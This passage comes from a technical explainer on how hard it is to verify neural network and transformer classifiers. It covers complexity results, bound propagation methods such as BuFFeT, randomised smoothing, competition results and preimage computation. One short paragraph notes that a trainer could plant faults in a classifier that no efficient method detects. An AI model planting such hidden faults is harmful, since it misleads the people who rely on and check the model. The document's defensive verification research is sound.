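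The translation needs a repair if the inputs can be any real numbers, as they can when a verification program treats the input as a vector. The formula "(a or a or a) and (not a or not a or not a)" is a contradiction, but at a = ½ both sums are 1.5, both units output 1 and the network accepts. Sälzer and Lange rule out such values by also requiring that

ReLU(½ − a) + ReLU(a − ½) − ½ = 0

which holds only for a = 0 and a = 1. As they point out, an earlier proof by Katz and colleagues had relied on a test that every number from 0 to 1 passes.

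They also show that the question belongs to NP. Given a guess of which ReLU neurons are on and which are off, the network becomes a set of linear equations and inequalities, and linear programming can check in polynomial time whether any input satisfies them. The difficulty thus comes from choosing among on-off patterns, the same patterns that Chu and colleagues counted. If the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit, the question can be answered in polynomial time. Without ReLU neurons, a network's output is a linear function of the input plus a constant, and *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that every question of this kind is then a single linear program.

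Sälzer and Lange prove that the question remains NP-hard under other simplifications too. It is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. Limiting the number of inputs does not make the question easy in general either. A network with one hidden layer of n neurons and d inputs has at most on the order of n^d linear pieces, and a program can check them one by one. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that this brute-force method is essentially optimal, provided that 3SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Each additional input can multiply the work by n, and the vector for a single BERT token has 768 numbers.

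### From a specification to a search

These results are about whether a network accepts any input, but the user of a classifier wants to know whether it makes any errors. A specification turns the second question into the first. Suppose a company requires its spam filter to catch every message that contains both "lottery" and "wire transfer". An error is a message with both phrases that the filter labels "not spam". Adding a few lines of code to the filter gives a program that outputs 1 for exactly these messages. The error region is empty if and only if no message makes the program output 1.

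In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer and colleagues negate a specification in the same way. Their example is a classifier that should accept a text only if a value from a given set directly follows each key. Checking it means searching for an accepted text in which some key has no such value directly after it. They treat finding which spam words suffice to make a filter reject a message as a related search, so the hardness results also affect explanations of that kind.

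Checking specifications is, in general, at least as hard as satisfiability. If the specification is that every text is negative, the error region is the preimage of "positive". A program that could decide whether the error region is empty for every classifier and specification could therefore also solve satisfiability.

One wrongly labelled message proves that a filter makes errors, and anyone can check it by running the filter. There may be no comparably simple proof that a filter makes none. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that deciding whether all of a network's outputs stay within a given limit is coNP-hard, even for a network with one hidden layer and one output. If NP and coNP are different, as most computer scientists believe, then some networks without errors have no short, quickly checkable proof of that fact.

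### Transformers that read texts of any length

The question is even harder for transformers, because they can in theory read texts of any length, while a ReLU network has a fixed number of inputs. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange study an idealised class of encoders with hard attention. A hard attention head uses only the position with the highest score, or the average of the positions that tie for it. The encoders also receive each token's position i and the sum of all positions up to i, and they calculate without rounding errors.

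The proof uses a tiling puzzle. A finite set of tile types comes with rules about which types may lie side by side and which may lie one above the other. The player chooses a number of rows and must fill a staircase with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on, beginning and ending with prescribed tiles. No program can decide for every set of rules whether the puzzle has a solution.

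Sälzer and colleagues write a filled staircase as a text, row by row, with one token per tile. They build a four-layer encoder that accepts exactly the texts that solve the puzzle. The first two layers calculate each token's row and column. In the third layer, one attention head retrieves the previous tile, another the next tile, and a third the tile in the same column of the next row, so that small feed-forward networks can check the rules. The last layer combines the checks into one answer.

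If a program could decide whether such an encoder accepts at least one text, it could also decide whether the puzzle has a solution, which no program can do in general. Satisfiability is therefore undecidable for this class. Running the encoder on all texts in order of length will eventually find an accepted text if one exists. Otherwise the search never ends, and no program can recognise every such case. Satisfiability remains undecidable with limited precision, as long as the number of bits may grow with the logarithm of the text's length.

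Real classifiers use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight. The paper left open whether its results extend to softmax attention, but *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) showed that the undecidability result does. Its encoders have only two attention layers and receive no information about token order, but they can count. If all scores are equal, softmax attention computes a plain average, so for a text of n tokens, x of which are "good", one average gives the share x/n. The network can then write this share at every "good" and 0 at every other position, and a second average gives (x/n)².

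In this way an encoder can test equations between word counts. For example, it could accept a text if the number x of "good" and the number y of "bad" satisfy x² − 2y² = 1, as 3 and 2 do. The encoder then accepts at least one text exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers. No program can decide this for all polynomial equations, a result that settled Hilbert's tenth problem. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) uses the same connection for a model with average-hard attention. The softmax result does not hold for encoders with a single attention layer.

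### Limits on length and precision

Most classifiers have a maximum input length, such as the 512 tokens of the BERT guard that Kezins and colleagues tested. A limit makes the question decidable for every encoder that a computer can run, because a program can try every text up to that length. Sälzer and colleagues find that the question's difficulty depends on how the limit is written. The number 512 takes 512 strokes in unary notation and ten digits in binary. Complexity theory measures running time against the length of the written question, and each extra binary digit doubles the length of text that the question can allow. For encoders at least as powerful as their idealised class, satisfiability is NP-complete with a unary limit and NEXPTIME-complete with a binary one.

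The unary result is more informative for a classifier with a limit of 512 tokens. The evidence for "yes" is a text within that limit, which the classifier can check in a fraction of a second, though finding the text may take far longer.

A computer also stores each number with a fixed number of bits, which limits what an encoder can distinguish. In a long enough text, for instance, softmax weights become too small to represent. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange consider encoders whose position signals repeat after a fixed number of tokens. They prove that if such an encoder accepts any text, it also accepts one of at most exponential length, because a longer text must contain passages that can be removed without changing the output. A program can therefore decide whether the encoder accepts any text by guessing one of that length and checking it, which puts the question in NEXPTIME.

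With fixed-width numbers, the question is still decidable when the position signals can be arbitrary, and it is NEXPTIME-hard. The hardness proof does not apply to encoders with repeating signals, because the encoder in the proof must detect when a text is too long, which would require signals with an exponentially long period. So nobody has yet shown that the NEXPTIME method is the best possible for these encoders.

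### How long an exact description can become

A finite automaton is a natural way to describe completely which texts a transformer accepts. It reads a text one token at a time and is always in one of a finite number of states, so one can draw it as a diagram of circles and arrows. For texts of any length, an automaton for the toy classifier that outputs "positive" if a text contains "good" but not "not" needs three states: one before either word has appeared, one after "good" alone, and one after "not". A person can understand this diagram at a glance, and a program can quickly decide whether an automaton accepts any text at all or whether two automata accept the same texts.

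*Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that some transformers are equivalent only to enormous automata. The transformers it studies use unique-hard attention, in which each head copies the vector from the single position with the highest score. If several positions tie, the head takes the leftmost or the rightmost. These transformers have no position signals, but a head may be restricted to the positions before or after the current one.

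The proof begins with a transformer that accepts only texts containing a complete binary count. With four bits, the text has to look like this:

0000 a # 0001 b # 0010 c # … # 1111 b #

At each "#", an attention head finds the previous "#", and the network checks that the number has gone up by one. With 4-bit numbers, the shortest accepted text has 16 blocks of six symbols, or 96 symbols. With 20-bit numbers, it has about 23 million symbols, but the transformer grows only moderately because each extra bit requires only a few more checks.

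Bergsträßer and colleagues then stack many such counts as the rows of a table. A head can find the same column in the previous row by looking for the last block with the same number. This lets the transformer check each step of a computation that uses exponentially large memory. They choose a computation that counts through all 2^n-bit numbers, so the shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2^n) symbols. The transformer's size grows only polynomially in n, but at n = 10 that text has more than 10^308 symbols.

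If an automaton accepts at least one text, it accepts one no longer than its number of states. An automaton for this transformer must therefore have at least 2^(2^n) states, so it is doubly exponentially larger than the transformer. Formulas of linear temporal logic, which describe texts by statements such as "every 'not' comes before some 'good'", can be shorter than automata, but here they must still be exponentially larger than the transformer. Recurrent neural networks, an older design that reads a text from one end to the other with a fixed amount of memory, must also be exponentially larger.

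Bergsträßer and colleagues also give an upper bound on the size of an exact description. Their method turns any transformer of their kind into an equivalent formula that is at most exponentially larger, and hence into an automaton that is at most doubly exponentially larger. An exact description therefore always exists in their model, but no general method can guarantee one that a person could read. This limit concerns the worst transformers, and others may have short descriptions, as the toy classifier does. It also applies only to exact descriptions of all accepted texts, so a sound rule that covers part of a preimage can still be short.

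The only text a small transformer accepts can contain a count of this length, so it is hard to find out whether the transformer accepts any text at all. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that this problem, called the emptiness problem, is EXPSPACE-complete. So is the equivalence problem, which is to decide whether two transformers accept exactly the same texts. A developer would face the equivalence problem after compressing a classifier, if they wanted to be sure that no label had changed. So would someone who wanted to check a transformer for errors against a second one whose labels were always right, since the first would be free of errors exactly when the two were equivalent.

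The result depends on how attention heads break ties. The hardness proof works if every head attends only to earlier positions and picks the rightmost one in a tie. If every head picks the leftmost instead, the emptiness problem is in NEXPTIME.

### How the models differ from each other and from BERT

The hardness results concern different classes of transformers, so one cannot simply combine them or apply the strongest one to BERT. The table compares their assumptions. Every row except the last is for texts of any length.

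| Model | Attention | Information about order | Numbers | Does it accept any text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sälzer and colleagues, idealised class | all positions tied for the top score | each position and a running sum of positions | exact, or with bits growing as the logarithm of the length | undecidable |
| Sälzer and colleagues, fixed-width class | softmax or hard | any position signal | fixed number of bits | decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
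| Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues | softmax | none | no fixed limit on bits | undecidable |
| Bergsträßer and colleagues | one top-scoring position | restriction to earlier or later positions | exact fractions or a fixed number of bits | EXPSPACE-complete |
| BERT with a limit of 512 tokens | softmax | one learned vector per position | fixed number of bits | decidable in principle by trying every text |

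The NEXPTIME and EXPSPACE bounds are compatible, because "NEXPTIME-hard" is only a lower bound and the two models have different abilities. The large counters of Bergsträßer and colleagues rely on heads that ignore later positions and break ties between earlier ones by picking the nearest. The encoders of Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange let heads look at any position and can use position signals that the other model lacks.

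BERT fits neither description exactly. According to Bergsträßer and colleagues, unique-hard attention can recognise every set of texts that softmax transformers with fixed precision can, and possibly more. A softmax transformer may therefore be unable to recognise a set of texts that makes the emptiness problem hard for unique-hard attention, or may have to be much larger to do so. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave the succinctness of fixed-precision softmax transformers to future work, so the EXPSPACE result does not cover BERT.

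### Worst cases and trained classifiers

A hardness result means that no efficient program answers the question for every network in a class. It describes how the required computation grows as networks and texts get larger, but does not determine how much any particular classifier requires. For one fine-tuned BERT with a limit of 512 tokens, a given specification either holds or does not, and none of these theorems rules out a short proof either way.

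Trained classifiers may well be easier than the worst case. Researchers made the difficult transformers by building puzzles and counters into them by hand, and classifying sentiment doesn't obviously require a counter with 2^n bits. The small trained networks that Chu and colleagues examined also had far fewer on-off patterns than their number of neurons would allow. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that cannot hold large counters and are therefore easier to verify. They also call it an open question whether transformers can learn such compact constructions from data, with mixed evidence so far.

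Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues trained ordinary softmax encoders, without position signals, to decide whether the number of b's in a text is at most the k-th power of the number of a's. For each k from 1 to 5, the best encoder was at least 99% accurate on texts of up to 500 letters and at least 94% accurate on texts of 501 to 1,000 letters. Training can thus closely approximate the kind of counting used in their undecidability proof. But the proof depends on exact counting, and an encoder that is wrong on 1% of texts does not count exactly, so this evidence suggests caution in applying the proof to trained encoders.

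Adding a little random noise to every weight does not make exact verification of ReLU networks easy, according to Soltanalian (2026), *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*. The paper tests mathematically whether hard networks depend on perfectly tuned weights, which training would never produce. In its analysis, an opponent chooses the network before the noise is added. In other fields, this kind of analysis has explained why some algorithms with terrible worst cases work well in practice, because the noise destroys the rare coincidences that make an instance hard.

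Adding small random noise to the weights of a ReLU network does not always make it fast to verify. Soltanalian starts from formulas in which either all clauses can be true at once or at least a tenth of them are always false. Telling these two cases apart is already NP-hard. For a formula with 6,000 clauses, the corresponding network has a maximum output of 2,000 in the first case and at most 1,800 in the second. The verifier has to decide whether the output ever exceeds 1,900, so the noise changes the answer only if it shifts the maximum by at least 100. With noise of about 0.0005 on weights between −1 and 1, this almost never happens. A verifier that was always correct, and fast on average after the noise whatever the original network, would give a fast randomised solution to every problem in NP. The theorem covers networks that an opponent has chosen, and Soltanalian explicitly does not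 claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

If someone else trained the classifier, they could realistically have planted faults in it. Under common cryptographic assumptions, the trainer can in some cases plant faults that no efficient method will find, even with full access to the weights.

Practical results so far don't show how hard trained transformers are to verify, because slow progress may reflect either the difficulty of the problem or how little work has gone into it. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe substantial progress on verifying feed-forward networks, with tools that compete every year, but consider transformers largely out of reach. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that researchers have addressed the verification of transformers only sparingly.

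One way around the hardness results is to ask about fewer inputs. If a sentence has five words and each can take one of four forms, there are 1,024 versions. A classifier that needs 10 milliseconds per text can label them all in about ten seconds, which gives an exact answer for this small region. With 20 such words there are about 1.1 trillion versions, and labeling them all would take about 350 years.

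The other way is to give up completeness. A verification method is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it certifies every true one. The undecidability theorems exclude only automatic methods that are both sound and complete. A method that sometimes returns "unknown" can still be sound, fast and useful. Sälzer and colleagues note that all the transformer verification methods they surveyed were incomplete.

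## Proving the label over a region and computing the region itself

A sound but incomplete method can still prove that a classifier gives the same label to every input in a region. Most such methods use bound propagation. They take a region around an input and compute, layer by layer, limits on every value in the network. They then check whether the right label still has the highest score in the worst case those limits allow.

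### Bounding every layer

The small review network from earlier, which computes

s = ReLU(g − n) + ReLU(n − g) − 0.5

and outputs "positive" if s is above 0, is enough to show the procedure. The review "good" has g = 1 and n = 0. Suppose the region lets g vary from 0.9 to 1 and n from 0 to 0.1. Then g − n lies between 0.8 and 1, and n − g lies between −1 and −0.8. ReLU leaves the first range alone and turns the second into 0, so s lies between 0.3 and 0.5. A few additions have proved the label "positive" for infinitely many points.

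The same procedure can fail to prove a true claim. Let g and n both vary from 0.3 to 0.7, so that g − n lies between −0.4 and 0.4. At most one of the two neurons is on at a time, so s is never above −0.1 and the whole region is negative. But the program calculates a separate range for each neuron, from 0 to 0.4. It then adds the two upper limits and subtracts 0.5, which gives an upper limit of 0.3 for s. No input in the region scores that high, but the program can't rule out a positive score, so it can't prove that the whole region is negative.

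Researchers call such a failed proof a false alarm. The correct answer at this point is "unknown", since the program has found no input with the wrong label.

Verifiers reduce false alarms by keeping each limit as a formula in the inputs instead of a fixed number. If t is g − n, then between t = −0.4 and t = 0.4, ReLU(t) stays on or below the line 0.5t + 0.2, which joins its two end points. The second neuron computes ReLU(−t), so its line is −0.5t + 0.2. When the program adds the two lines, t cancels and the sum is 0.4, so s is at most −0.1 and the proof succeeds. For a lower limit, any line αt with α between 0 and 1 works, and the program can choose the α that helps the proof most.

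If straight-line bounds are still too loose, the program can split the region. Where t is positive, the first neuron is on and the second is off, so the network is exactly linear. It is also exactly linear in the other part. Verifiers that keep splitting until every proof succeeds or they find a counterexample are complete for ReLU networks. Their running time can double with every split, and the hardness results give reason to expect this exponential growth.

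For a text classifier, the region usually lies around the vectors of a real sentence. A common choice is to let the vector of one word move while the others stay fixed, and to limit the total change to ε, added up over all its numbers. The program then derives a linear lower bound w·x + b on the margin, the score of the right label minus the highest other score. The worst point for a linear function is easy to find, because the whole change should go into the number with the largest coefficient. The margin is therefore at least

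w·x₀ + b − ε · max|w_j|

where x₀ is the original vector. If w·x₀ + b is 0.6 and the largest coefficient is 2, then a region with ε = 0.2 has a margin of at least 0.2, and the label is proved.

### The product inside attention

Verifying a transformer takes more than bounding each ReLU with lines. Each attention weight in BERT starts from a sum of 64 products q·k, and both factors change with the input, so the verifier also has to bound each product between two planes.

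Suppose q lies between −1 and 1, and k between 0 and 2. Two planes that never fall below the product are

2q − k + 2  and  k.

Both planes are valid upper bounds because the first exceeds the product by (q + 1)(2 − k) and the second by k(1 − q), and neither amount can be negative in this range. Neither plane is closer to the product everywhere. At q = 1 and k = 1, the product is 1, the first plane gives 3 and the second gives 1. At q = −1 and k = 2, the product is −2, the first plane gives −2 and the second gives 2.

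The better plane depends on what the network does next with the product. If the next step uses only an upper limit on qk, the second plane gives the exact limit, 2, while the first gives 4. If the next step computes qk − 2q, the first plane bounds this by 2 − k, whose maximum of 2 is again the exact limit, while the second bounds it by k − 2q, which can reach 4.

The first widely used verifier for transformers, which Shi and colleagues published in 2020, always uses the first plane. Taking the lower of the two planes at every point would give a tighter bound, but the result has a crease, so it is no longer a plane. A verifier that kept both planes for every product would soon have to track exponentially many combinations.

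Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, get around this by rewriting the crease as a ReLU. For any two numbers a and b,

min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b).

The verifier already bounds ReLU with straight lines. Replacing ReLU(a − b) with its lower limit α(a − b) gives (1 − α)a + αb, which is a weighted average of the two planes, so it is also a plane. Setting α = 0 gives the plane of Shi and colleagues, and α = 1 gives the other one. In the example, α = ½ gives q + 1. Every α from 0 to 1 is sound, so a bad choice of α can make a proof fail but can't make a false claim pass. The lower limits on the product work the same way.

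Liu and colleagues call the method BuFFeT and offer two ways to choose α for each product. The first is a rule from ordinary ReLU verification, which picks 0 or 1 depending on whether the range of a − b extends further below or above zero. In the example, a − b runs from −4 to 4, so the rule gives no reason to prefer either value. This always happens when the ranges of q and k are taken separately, as in the paper's formula, because the two ends of the range of a − b are then equally far from zero. The rule can choose between 0 and 1 only if the program also uses the fact that q and k depend on the same words.

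The second way improves all the α values by gradient steps, as in training a network, and stops as soon as the lower limit on the margin rises above zero.

The rest of the attention layer also contains products. To bound softmax, the verifier encloses the exponential between straight lines and rewrites the division as multiplication by a reciprocal, which creates another product to bound. Multiplying the attention weights by the value vectors V x_i creates yet another. Loose bounds in one layer widen the ranges that the next layer starts from, so the looseness builds up with depth.

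### How much the tighter planes gain

Liu and colleagues tested BuFFeT on ten sentiment classifiers, five trained on film reviews and five on Yelp reviews. Eight were plain encoders with 1, 2, 3 or 6 layers and vectors of 512 numbers. The other two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact relative of BERT with four layers and vectors of 312 numbers. Accuracy was between 81% and 83% on the film reviews and slightly above 91% on Yelp. Each model was tested on 140 tasks, 1,400 in all. In each task, one word's vector could move, and the verifier searched for the largest ε at which it could still prove the label. The search started at 0.01 and doubled ε until a proof failed, then narrowed the range between the last ε that succeeded and the first that failed.

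With one layer, the new method and that of Shi and colleagues gave similar results. With six layers, the rule reached an ε up to 1.8 times as large as the older method's, and the gradient version reached one up to 3.6 times as large. For TinyBERT, the best gain was about 2.7 times. But the rule did worse than the older method on some tasks, and the gradient version did worse on one.

The better results of the gradient version take much longer to compute. The table shows the average time for one task.

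| Model | Shi and colleagues | BuFFeT, rule | BuFFeT, gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, film reviews | 0.06 s | 0.09 s | 5.77 s |
| 6 layers, film reviews | 11.38 s | 12.57 s | 973.50 s |
| TinyBERT, film reviews | 4.30 s | 5.27 s | 281.07 s |
| 6 layers, Yelp | 8.05 s | 9.43 s | 673.42 s |
| TinyBERT, Yelp | 2.29 s | 3.34 s | 175.38 s |

Spending sixteen minutes on one word in one sentence is acceptable for a few important inputs, but not for a whole test set. Across all models, the gradient version took 33 to 97 times as long as the older method.

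The gradient version uses some of its extra time to remove false alarms. In one Yelp task with a fixed ε, the older method could not prove the label because its lower limit on the margin was negative. The gradient version raised its own limit above zero after about 800 steps, which proved the label.

A second experiment showed more modest gains. Liu and colleagues fixed ε on the three-layer film-review model and compared how much each method raised the lower limit on the margin. BuFFeT raised it by an average of 0.46%, a tighter softmax bound from earlier work raised it by 1.18%, and the two together raised it by 1.61%. So the product is only one source of looseness, and it is not the largest at this ε.

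These numbers don't measure how close the verifier comes to the largest ε at which the label really holds, because nobody knows that ε for these models. A search for counterexamples could at least give an upper limit on it. Liu and colleagues mention an exact method for transformers, but it applies to a variant that replaces softmax with a simpler function, and it scales less well to large models.

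### Regions defined by words and edits

Small movements of a vector are convenient for verification, but someone who runs a spam filter cares more about what happens when a sender changes words. A region of word substitutions is built from a list of permitted replacements for each word, such as "movie" and "picture" for "film".

A verifier can enclose the vectors of the words in such a list in a box. If the first number in the vectors of the three words is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, the first side of the box runs from 0.2 to 0.5, and so on for the other numbers. With one box for each word, a single run of bound propagation covers every combination of replacements, even the 1.1 trillion in the earlier example with 20 words. False alarms are more likely, because the proof must also hold for the many vectors in the box that belong to none of the listed words. Each replacement must have as many tokens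 as the original word, or all later tokens shift position.

Growth bounds are an alternative that takes less computation. They limit how much the margin can fall when one word changes, whatever the other words are. Suppose the margin is 2.0, three words may change, and their permitted replacements can lower the margin by at most 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4. Changing the words one after the other lowers the margin by at most 1.9, so no combination changes the label. The work grows with the number of words rather than the number of combinations. But the bound assumes that the worst replacement for each word coincides with the worst setting of all the others, which may never happen.

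Replacement lists leave out typing errors, inserted words and deleted words. Edit distance covers these by counting the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. For a text of 100 characters in an alphabet of 26 letters and the space, about 5,300 texts are one edit away and roughly 14 million are two edits away. At 10 milliseconds per text, running a classifier on the first set takes less than a minute, while the second takes about 39 hours.

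Bound propagation handles insertions poorly, because one inserted character shifts everything after it. The region has to let each later position hold either its original character or the character before it. If the verifier treats the positions as independent, it also includes texts in which some of these characters have shifted and others have not, and there are far more of these than texts one edit away.

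A proof that a classifier's label stays the same across a region is only useful if the correct label stays the same there too. Changing one letter in "The film was not bad" gives "The film was now bad". A certificate that covers all texts within one edit of the first sentence would prove that the classifier gives both sentences the same label, so it must get one of them wrong.

### Random changes and a probabilistic guarantee

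Randomised smoothing replaces the classifier with a vote, so there is no need to bound the network. A program makes many randomly changed copies of the text, runs the classifier on each, and outputs the most frequent label. If an attacker changes only a few words, most of the copies are hardly affected, so each label's share of the vote can change only slightly.

One simple variant hides words at random. Take a review of 100 words and let each random version keep 10 of them. If an attacker has changed four words, the chance that a version keeps at least one of the four is

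1 − (90 · 89 · 88 · 87) / (100 · 99 · 98 · 97) ≈ 0.35.

In the remaining 65% of cases, the classifier receives the same input as before the attack. So if "positive" originally received at least 90% of the votes, it still receives at least 55% and keeps its majority. If the attacker changes five words, the guaranteed share falls to 48% and the proof fails. The guarantee for four words holds whichever four the attacker changes and whatever replaces them. If each word is one token from BERT's vocabulary, it covers more than 10^24 texts.

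The derivation uses nothing about the network, so it works with black-box access and for models of any size. For example, CluCERT applies smoothing to larger language models than those in the BuFFeT experiments.

This guarantee is weaker than bound propagation's in one respect, because it relies on an estimate. There are about 17 trillion ways to keep 10 of 100 words, so the program estimates the share of votes from a random sample. If 9,200 of 10,000 random versions are labeled "positive", Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of 90% on the true share. The chance that this procedure gives a bound above the true share is at most 1 in 1,000. The guarantee relies on the bound, so it has the same chance of being wrong. More samples can reduce that chance but not remove it.

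The certificate also applies only to the vote. The original classifier may still change its label when someone changes a single word, so a user who wants the guarantee has to deploy the vote. Classifying 10,000 versions of a review takes 100 seconds at 10 milliseconds per run. The vote may also be less accurate, because in this example the classifier sees only a tenth of the review's words. Hiding fewer words improves accuracy but makes each version more likely to contain one of the attacker's words.

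### What current verifiers can solve

The clearest evidence of what current tools can do comes from an annual competition in which the organisers run every tool on the same problems. Each problem consists of a network, a region, a claim about the output and a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and lost 150 for an incorrect answer. The winner of the main track, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with splitting and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%).

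The competition's text benchmark, safeNLP, has 1,080 problems. Half the material comes from a dataset of questions about whether a chatbot is a robot, and half from a dataset of medical queries. For each sentence of the positive class, the benchmark's designers produced variants by changing characters, words or whole sentences. They turned them all into vectors with a pre-trained language model and took the smallest box containing these vectors. The claim to be proved is that a classifier labels every point in the box "positive".

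Two tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, solved all 1,080 problems within the limit of 20 seconds each. They proved the claim for 418 boxes and found a counterexample in the other 662 (61%). Each counterexample is a vector that the classifier labels wrongly, even though its designers had trained it to withstand such attacks. The vector may not correspond to any sentence.

Finding the counterexamples was easier than proving the true claims. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that combines a gradient search with plain bound propagation, also found all 662 counterexamples, but it proved only 161 of the 418 true claims because its bounds were too loose for the other 257.

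The perfect score is weak evidence about BERT-sized models. The networks in safeNLP have 30 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons and about 4,000 parameters. Their input is a sentence vector, so the proofs cover only a small classifier head, not the language model that produced the vector.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Another benchmark contains image generators of up to 68 million parameters, some with transformer layers, and the best tools solved 20 of its 21 problems, in which only five input numbers vary. The competition's benchmark of image transformers has only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters per model but 3,072 varying inputs. Its designers limited the models to two or three layers with three attention heads each and replaced the usual normalisation with one that is easier to handle. They also removed images on which simple bound propagation already succeeds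 or an attack finds a counterexample. Each pixel may change by 1/255 of its range, and the tools have 100 seconds per image. A text of eight tokens in BERT has 8 × 768 = 6,144 input numbers, twice as many as these images, and BERT has 12 layers.

One benchmark directly relevant to the hardness results consists of 100 networks built from random 3SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved all 100 instances, although 100 variables allow about 10^30 combinations of values. This is compatible with NP-hardness, but it shows that translating a 3SAT formula into a network of this size does not by itself make the problem hard.

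Ladner and colleagues also describe image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves the label over the whole region. On small colour photographs with pixel changes of up to 2/255, one network had an ordinary accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0%. With changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design reached 57.2% and 35.5%. α,β-CROWN gave no answer within 1,000 seconds for 5% of the 60,000 proofs the designers attempted across six such networks.

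Verification tools make mistakes. On safeNLP, NeuralSAT gave 86 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and nnenum gave 54. Even α,β-CROWN received one penalty, on a benchmark with hidden counterexamples designed to catch false proofs. Vibecheck's developers had an AI coding assistant write the program over two months, and it came second overall. Many verifiers model the network in exact real numbers, but the network runs with rounded ones, so the modelled and running networks can give different labels to inputs very close to the boundary between two labels. A counterexample can be checked by running the network on it, but a proof currently has to be taken on trust. The organisers eventually aim to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

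### From a label back to its inputs

So far, the verifier has been given a region and has checked whether one label holds throughout it. The reverse task is to start from a label and compute the region where it holds. Zhang and colleagues do this with PREMAP, which uses the same linear bounds to describe inputs.

If g and n in the small review network each run from 0 to 1, the possible inputs form a square. The exact preimage of "positive" is two triangles in opposite corners of that square, one where g − n is above 0.5 and one where n − g is. Together they cover 25% of the square. PREMAP computes an inner region that lies within the preimage (an under-approximation) and an outer region that contains it (an over-approximation).

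A lower bound on the score gives the inner region. Over the whole square, s is at least g − n − 0.5, because the second ReLU is never negative. Wherever g − n − 0.5 is positive, s is positive too, so the preimage contains the first triangle, which covers 12.5% of the square. An upper bound gives the outer region. The straight lines above the two ReLUs add up to 1, so s is at most 0.5. Because this bound is positive everywhere, it rules out no points, and the outer region is the whole square.

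PREMAP now splits the square. Cutting it where g = n separates the part where the first neuron is on from the part where the second is on. In each part, the network is linear and the bounds are exact, so the inner and outer regions both become the two triangles. A cut through the middle of the range of g helps less, because the program can then find both triangles from inside, but the outer region remains the whole square.

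Networks with several labels need one condition for each competing label. In the parking example with four lots, an input belongs to the preimage of lot 1 if the score of lot 1 is at least as high as each of the other three. Each comparison yields one linear inequality for the inner region and one for the outer, and the inputs that satisfy all of them form a polytope. For lot 2, the first inner inequality was

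−4.12x₁ + x₂ + 2.98 ≥ 0.

The point (0.9, 0.5) lies in the square that the network should assign to lot 1, but substituting it into the inner inequality gives −0.23, so the first inner polytope excludes it. The corresponding outer inequality is −12.23x₁ − x₂ + 15.18 ≥ 0. Its left side equals −3.67 at (1.5, 0.5), which proves that the network does not assign that point to lot 1.

The full algorithm repeats a short loop:

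1. Compute an inner or outer polytope for the whole input box.
2. Pick the piece in which the polytope and the true preimage seem to differ most in volume.
3. Cut this piece in two, either halfway along one input or at the point where one neuron switches on.
4. Compute a new polytope for each half, adjusting the slopes α to improve its volume, and return to step 2.

The user can stop at any time and still have a sound result, because the pieces do not overlap and each polytope is sound on its own. The program estimates volumes in step 2 by running the network on random points, but it uses these estimates only to decide where to cut. When it cuts along an input, it tries every input and keeps the cut that most improves the estimated volume. When it cuts at a neuron, it gives priority to neurons that divide the piece into two parts of similar size.

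If some inputs in a box don't receive the label, a standard verifier returns one counterexample and stops. PREMAP can continue until the inner region covers, say, 90% of the box, which proves that at least 90% of the box receives the label.

Zhang and colleagues report that their rule for choosing the input to cut reached the same precision in about half the time their earlier version took. A further refinement, which takes the cuts at neurons into account when computing the bounds, improved precision by an average of up to 58.6% on a task with 784-pixel images of handwritten digits.

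Input cuts are practical when there are few inputs, as in the parking example. Halving a box once along each of its d inputs produces 2^d pieces. An eight-token text has 6,144 input numbers, which would give about 10^1849 pieces. Cuts at neurons avoid this, but PREMAP is designed for feed-forward ReLU networks, and attention stays nonlinear even when the neurons are fixed.

Volume is also a misleading measure when there are many inputs. If an inner box reaches 99% of the way along each of 768 dimensions, it covers only 0.99^768 of the volume, or about 0.04%. A nearly perfect description would therefore look like a failure, and a program that maximises volume may use its computation on corners that contain no text.

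### Following directions that leave the output unchanged

SiMEC is more exploratory and can be used on transformers. It starts from the vectors of a real input and moves them in directions that do not change the model's output.

In the small review network, the score depends only on g − n, so raising g and n by the same amount doesn't change it. For example, the score is 0.2 at both (0.8, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.2). In a transformer, the directions that keep the score constant differ from point to point. The program computes how the output changes with each input number, picks a direction in which these changes cancel, takes a small step, and repeats. If a classifier has a single score and the text has eight tokens, there are 6,144 input numbers and at least 6,143 independent directions in which the score stays constant to a first approximation.

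The resulting path shows that the classifier treats quite different vectors alike. If one word's vector can change a lot along the path without affecting the output, the classifier is insensitive to that change near this input, which may be a clue to what it ignores. The program can also step in directions that do change the output, to look for where the label switches.

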